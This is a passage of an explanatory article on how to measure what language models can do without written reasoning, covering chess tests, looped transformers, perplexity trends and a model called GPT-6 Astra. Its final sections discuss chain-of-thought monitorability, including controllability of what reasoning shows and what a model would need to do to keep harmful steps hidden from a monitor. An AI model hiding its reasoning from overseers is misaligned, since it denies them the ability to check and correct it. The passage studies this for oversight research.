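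To isolate depth, a tester should use positions that are nearly the same except for the length of the solution. Razlighi and colleagues describe a puzzle in which a rook sacrifice forces mate in three. With one extra white bishop on the board, the queen can mate immediately. Their model chose the right move in both versions. If a language model found only the immediate mate, its failure on the longer one would probably not be due to the format or to difficulty reading the board. But the shorter mate may also be a more familiar pattern, so the tester needs many pairs of different kinds.

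Changing one piece also helps detect moves copied from similar positions. In an example from *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), a newer Leela network advances a pawn to trap a white rook but does not do so if White has no pawn on b2.

Razlighi and colleagues tested this on thousands of positions. Their model is an image generator that receives a picture of the board and marks a move on it. It normally removes noise from the picture in 20 steps, but it solved more puzzles (62.5%) when its move was read after the first step. When changing a piece left the best move the same, the model kept its move 94.7% of the time. When the change made a different move best, the model found the new move 43.6% of the time and stayed with the old one 35.9% of the time. Copying the move from the most similar training position found the new best move only 6.7% of the time, so the model was responding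 to the position, though not reliably.

Flipping the board is another way to create unfamiliar positions without changing the depth of the solution. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) asked language models to evaluate rotated, mirrored and colour-swapped boards, and to reject illegal positions such as one with a white pawn on g1. Mirroring left to right preserves the solution if castling isn't possible, but rotating the board by 90 degrees does not, because pawns move in only one direction. A changed evaluation after a rotation therefore isn't necessarily a mistake.

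New positions protect against memorised puzzles. For Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025), a program generated 100 positions by having versions of Stockfish play each other in games that began with six random moves by each side. Each position has a single best move that the player in the game missed, and the program removed puzzles whose solution was an obvious capture. Five experienced players got between 40% and 75% right on samples of about 20 puzzles. The four who recorded their times averaged between 2 and 7 minutes per puzzle. Models can write up to a million tokens before they answer, so their scores measure written reasoning, but the same positions could test immediate answers.

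## How model size, training and architecture change the results

GPT-6 Astra can solve far more competition problems without chain of thought than Claude Opus 4.5 could less than a year earlier. Astra may have more layers, wider layers, better training data, different post-training (the training that follows a model's initial training on text) or a new architecture. Outsiders can't tell which of these explain the improvement, because Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the details.

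Comparing models from a single company is of limited help, because a new release usually changes more than one of size, training and architecture. Open-weight models have a known number of layers, but larger models tend to have more of them. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 80 layers and the 8-billion-parameter version has 32, so a higher score for the larger model could come from the extra layers or from the extra parameters in each layer. Separating the two effects requires models trained for that purpose.

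### More layers or wider layers

The width of a transformer is the number of values in its residual stream at each position. The number of parameters in the layers is roughly proportional to the number of layers times the square of the width, so a model with 16 layers and a width of 1,024 has about as many as one with 64 layers and a width of 512, around 200 million each. The two models also do a similar amount of arithmetic per token. But the narrow model has four times as many layers in which to carry out dependent steps during a pass, while the wide one can hold more information at each position.

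The chess experiment by Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters about the same, and going beyond eight layers brought little or no benefit. If an experiment adds layers without making them narrower, the deeper model also has more parameters, so it is less clear whether any improvement comes from depth.

A looped transformer gives a cleaner test because looping adds depth but no parameters. Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* explains the idea with Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open-weight model with 22 layers. The model feeds the output of the 22nd layer back into the first and runs through all 22 again before it predicts a token, so it does 44 layers of computation with 22 layers of weights.

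*Beyond Parameters*, a 2025 paper that Raschka discusses, used looping to separate knowledge from reasoning. Looping a model without adding parameters hardly changed how much information it could memorise, but made it better at multi-step mathematics problems. Adding parameters did increase how much it could memorise. Another 2025 paper, from Google, found that k layers run L times come close to an ordinary model with k × L layers on many reasoning tasks, according to 新智元's *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026), a Chinese article on Astra's design. This suggests that most of the benefit of extra layers on those tasks comes from the longer chain of computation, not the extra weights.

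A question that chains remembered facts needs both, parameters to store the facts and depth to combine them.

Running 22 layers twice takes about as much computation as running 44 different ones. *SMELT*, a September 2026 paper also covered by Raschka, tested whether the extra depth justifies the extra computation. Its models run the middle half of their layers twice. To keep the computation per token about the same, the researchers made the layers narrower, then added more experts (the alternative MLPs in a mixture-of-experts model) to restore the parameter count. They estimate that these models need 7% to 18% less training computation to predict text equally well. This modestly favours depth over width, but the result is for text prediction in general, not for answering hard questions in one forward pass.

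More layers don't help a model that hasn't learned a method that uses them, as the star-graph experiments showed. Changes to training alone can greatly improve results, as they did on Shi's two-hop questions.

### Better text prediction and better immediate answers

Most improvements to a model, whether in its size, its data or its architecture, also make it better at predicting text. The usual measure of this is perplexity. If p₁, p₂, …, p_N are the probabilities that the model gave to each of the N tokens that actually came next, then

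perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. If it gives half of the correct tokens a probability of 1/2 and the other half 1/8, its perplexity is 4.

A model with lower perplexity should give better immediate answers. During pretraining, a model has to predict each token in one forward pass, and a lot of writing states a result without the working. For example, to predict the total on an invoice well, the model has to add up the listed items inside its layers. Text of this kind trains the same ability that a no-CoT test measures. But a model can also lower its perplexity by memorising more facts or matching an author's style more closely, and neither requires longer chains of reasoning.

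In November 2026, Jeffrey Wang, Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers published a study of how training affects the monitorability of a model's chain of thought, meaning how well a reader can tell from it what the model is doing. They used two indirect measures. The first was no-CoT capability, which they compared with the perplexity of the base model (the model before post-training). The second was controllability, meaning how well a model can control what its written reasoning shows, for example by leaving out a topic when told to.

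The study found that lower perplexity and some architecture changes improve no-CoT capability, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to success. A reasoning model usually writes at length before answering during this training, so it gets little direct practice at answering immediately. This may be why the study links reinforcement learning to controllability and text prediction to no-CoT capability.

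The effect of reinforcement learning on controllability seems to have changed. In a March 2026 study, OpenAI found that controllability increases with model size but quickly decreases with more post-training, and saw this as good news for monitoring. By September, Tomek Korbak of OpenAI reported that controllability had risen during Astra's reinforcement learning, which had not happened with the company's earlier models. So a post-training result from one generation of models may not hold for the next.

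The link with perplexity doesn't separate the causes either, because nearly all of them lower perplexity. If a company doubled the number of layers and tripled the training data, and the new model had a lower perplexity and a longer no-CoT time horizon, nobody could say how much of the gain came from the layers. Testing one model at several points during its initial training would help, since its perplexity falls while its number of layers stays the same. If its immediate answers improved as much for a given drop in perplexity as they do between models, depth would probably matter less than training.

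### The trend without GPT-6 Astra

In the December 2026 post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover makes the stronger claim that lowering a base model's perplexity reliably increases what the finished model can do without written reasoning. Draganover credits OpenAI with publishing the relationship between its models' perplexity and their no-CoT time horizons, and calls on all the leading companies to do the same.

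The figures behind the claim come from Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), a short summary written by an AI model, so they may be unreliable. It describes a straight-line relationship. According to the analysis, this implies exponential growth in no-CoT capability. The analysis estimates that an internal OpenAI model can handle tasks of about 25 minutes, with a range of 15 to 50, and projects hour-long tasks by 2027 if the trend continues.

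It also covers 25 open-weight models. It estimates their perplexity on code, documents and Slack messages from inside one alignment team, text the models are unlikely to have seen in training. Including open-weight models matters because a pattern among one company's models could simply reflect how that company trains them.

Comparing perplexity across companies can be misleading, though, because their models split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well overall, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800. If the first has a perplexity of 8, the second has one of about 13.5, because the same total uncertainty is divided among fewer tokens. A fair comparison has to measure uncertainty per character instead.

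Closed models were also hard to test, because companies' public interfaces don't always let users switch reasoning off. The analysis excluded any Claude model that reasoned on more than 10% of the questions, and for the others it marked an answer wrong if the model had reasoned first. This keeps written reasoning from inflating the scores, but it can understate a model's accuracy by up to 10 percentage points.

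GPT-6 Astra does not fit the pattern of the earlier models. OpenAI included Astra when fitting its trend line, which makes Astra look on trend. When draganover fitted the line without it, Astra was about 6.6 standard deviations above the line on one benchmark, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was about 8 above on another.

Leaving one model out of the fit can change the result a lot, as an invented example shows. Suppose four models have horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 minutes, and each is better at predicting text than the last by the same amount. A fifth model, one step further on, has a horizon of 64 minutes. A line fitted to the logarithms of the first four horizons predicts 16 minutes for the fifth model, so its actual horizon is four times the trend. If the fit includes all five models, the line is steeper and predicts 37 minutes, so the fifth model's horizon is less than twice the prediction.

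Leaving Astra out of the fit is the right way to test whether the earlier trend predicted it. The size of the gap is harder to interpret. The standard deviation measures how far the earlier models scatter around their trend line, so if they lie close to it, even a moderate jump comes to many standard deviations. The trend may also stop being linear beyond the models used to fit it. And the two Astra results aren't independent evidence of a change in the trend, because the models probably share much of their design and training.

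Still, a gap that large suggests that something besides better text prediction improved Astra's immediate answers. The architecture could be the cause, but so could training data with more problems answered directly, or test questions that leaked into the training data. AISI could not rule out such a leak for its own mathematics test.

### Looping as an explanation for Astra

Shortly before Astra's release, The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth, another name for looping. OpenAI has not published Astra's architecture. Raschka thinks Astra very likely loops some of its layers, but attributes most of its success to better training methods and data.

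Looping could plausibly improve immediate answers, because a fact that emerges in a late layer can reach the early layers on the next loop. Biran and colleagues moved such facts back to earlier layers manually, using back-patching.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded to the report by saying that the depth of computation in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4" (quoted by Raschka). This doesn't confirm looping, because a model could reach the same depth with more ordinary layers. Pachocki also wrote that the chain of thought was becoming less useful for monitoring for reasons that don't depend on changes to the architecture.

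How much doubling a model's depth could help depends on the task. If the model uses one layer for each hop, twice as many layers allow about twice as many hops. If it uses a method like pointer doubling, doubling the number of rounds squares the number of hops it can cover, for example from 16 to 256.

Given Pachocki's limit, looping could still account for a large part of Astra's improvement, but it is unlikely to explain a several-fold increase on every kind of task by itself. The OpenAI study found that some architectural changes improve no-CoT reasoning, which is compatible with this but doesn't show how much looping contributed to Astra. The best test would be to train two models on the same data with the same number of parameters, one looped and one not, and compare their immediate answers. OpenAI could do this, but outsiders can only do it on a much smaller scale.

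### When one pass is several runs through the layers

In an ordinary model, one forward pass is one run through the layers, but a looped model can take several runs to produce one token. Although its immediate answers still contain no written reasoning, a tester can't determine from the number of layers alone how much serial computation went into them.

The table shows three open designs that Raschka describes. The last runs two layers once, repeats a block of four layers, and then runs two final layers.

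| Model | Layers with their own weights | Runs of the repeated layers | Layers of computation per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 22 | 2 | 44 |
| Ouro-Thinking 2.6B | 48 | 4 | 192 |
| Latent-reasoning model, 3.5 billion parameters | 8 | 8 | 36 |
| The same model | 8 | 32 | 132 |
| The same model | 8 | 64 | 260 |

Users can set the number of repetitions when they run the 3.5-billion-parameter model, so the same weights can give immediate answers with very different serial depth. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, stopped improving after about eight repetitions, while scores on GSM8K's word problems and HumanEval's programming tasks kept rising. This suggests that the benefit of extra depth depends on how many steps a task needs, although these aren't pure no-CoT results because the model can also write out its reasoning.

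A no-CoT score for a model that repeats its layers means little unless the tester also reports the number of repetitions. This number is hard to report for some designs because they set it separately for each token. A hard question may then get more serial computation than an easy one, even when both answers are one token long. With a closed model like Astra, a tester can count the reasoning tokens but not the repetitions.

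This doesn't make the scores wrong. A tester who wants to know what a model can do without leaving a written record should count the looped computation, since nobody can read it. But if Astra solves a longer chain than Opus 4.5, that doesn't show Astra uses each layer better.

Looping also differs from designs that carry hidden results from one token to the next. *Full-bandwidth transformer*, an August 2026 paper that Raschka covers, describes a model that combines each new token with the final internal state from the previous pass. Such a model could carry intermediate results forward even while writing a meaningless count before the answer.

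### What written reasoning still reveals

If a model can solve a problem without writing out its steps, its written reasoning may leave out the ones a monitor needs to see. The Stack reported that OpenAI, in its own tests, found "a substantial decrease" in how well Astra's chain of thought can be monitored compared with earlier models.

Shorter reasoning partly explains the decline in monitorability. Raschka argues that this need not be worrying, because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and has less to correct. He points out that OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar performance, and that few people would conclude that Sol is much harder to interpret. This is a good argument against treating short reasoning as a sign of deception, but it is less reassuring about oversight, because a monitor has less to read whatever the reason. Shorter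 reasoning also doesn't seem to account for the whole decline. According to the passage The Stack quotes, Astra was significantly less monitorable than Sol at most output lengths, even for a monitor that also saw its actions.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) describes a trade-off between using a larger model and letting a smaller one reason for longer. A company could choose the smaller model and accept some loss of efficiency to get more written reasoning to inspect.

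Both OpenAI and AISI expect monitoring to get harder. OpenAI concludes in its study that models will become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as they become more intelligent, though it acknowledges that both of its measures are imperfect. In May 2026, AISI warned that the foundations of oversight were likely to erode unless someone intervened, according to Taylor and colleagues' December report. 凤凰网科技 reports that AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

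The ability to reason without writing out the steps is not evidence that a model hides its reasoning. To evade a monitor that reads the chain of thought, a model would also have to do something harmful and keep all signs of it out of the text.

Tests so far suggest that current models struggle to hide reasoning when a task needs a lot of it. AISI found that recent models are better than older ones at leaving out specified content when told to, but struggle to keep doing so when the reasoning runs to tens of thousands of words. It has no data on how often models leave content out in ordinary use. OpenAI gave Astra hidden mathematics problems to solve alongside its main task, and a monitor looking for such work always detected it. But mathematics may be an unusually hard case for the model, since many harmful actions need little calculation.

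If models get better at answering without written reasoning because they get better at predicting text, the ability will be hard to avoid, since companies lower perplexity to make their models more useful. According to Barlark's summary of the December analysis, stopping the growth of no-CoT capability would probably require halting improvements in perplexity, but that might not be enough, because a new architecture could still increase the capability.

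Companies can at least measure the change and publish the results. In a 2025 paper, Korbak and colleagues, including Pachocki, asked developers to evaluate and report how monitorable their models are. Constantin (2026) writes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that under the European Union's code of practice, developers report this to the EU's AI Office.

Training can also make the written reasoning more informative. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe an extra stage of post-training that rewards a model for making its chain of thought carry more information about its final output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, for example because other training had compressed it, and monitorability improved in all three. This training does not remove a model's ability to answer without writing out its reasoning.
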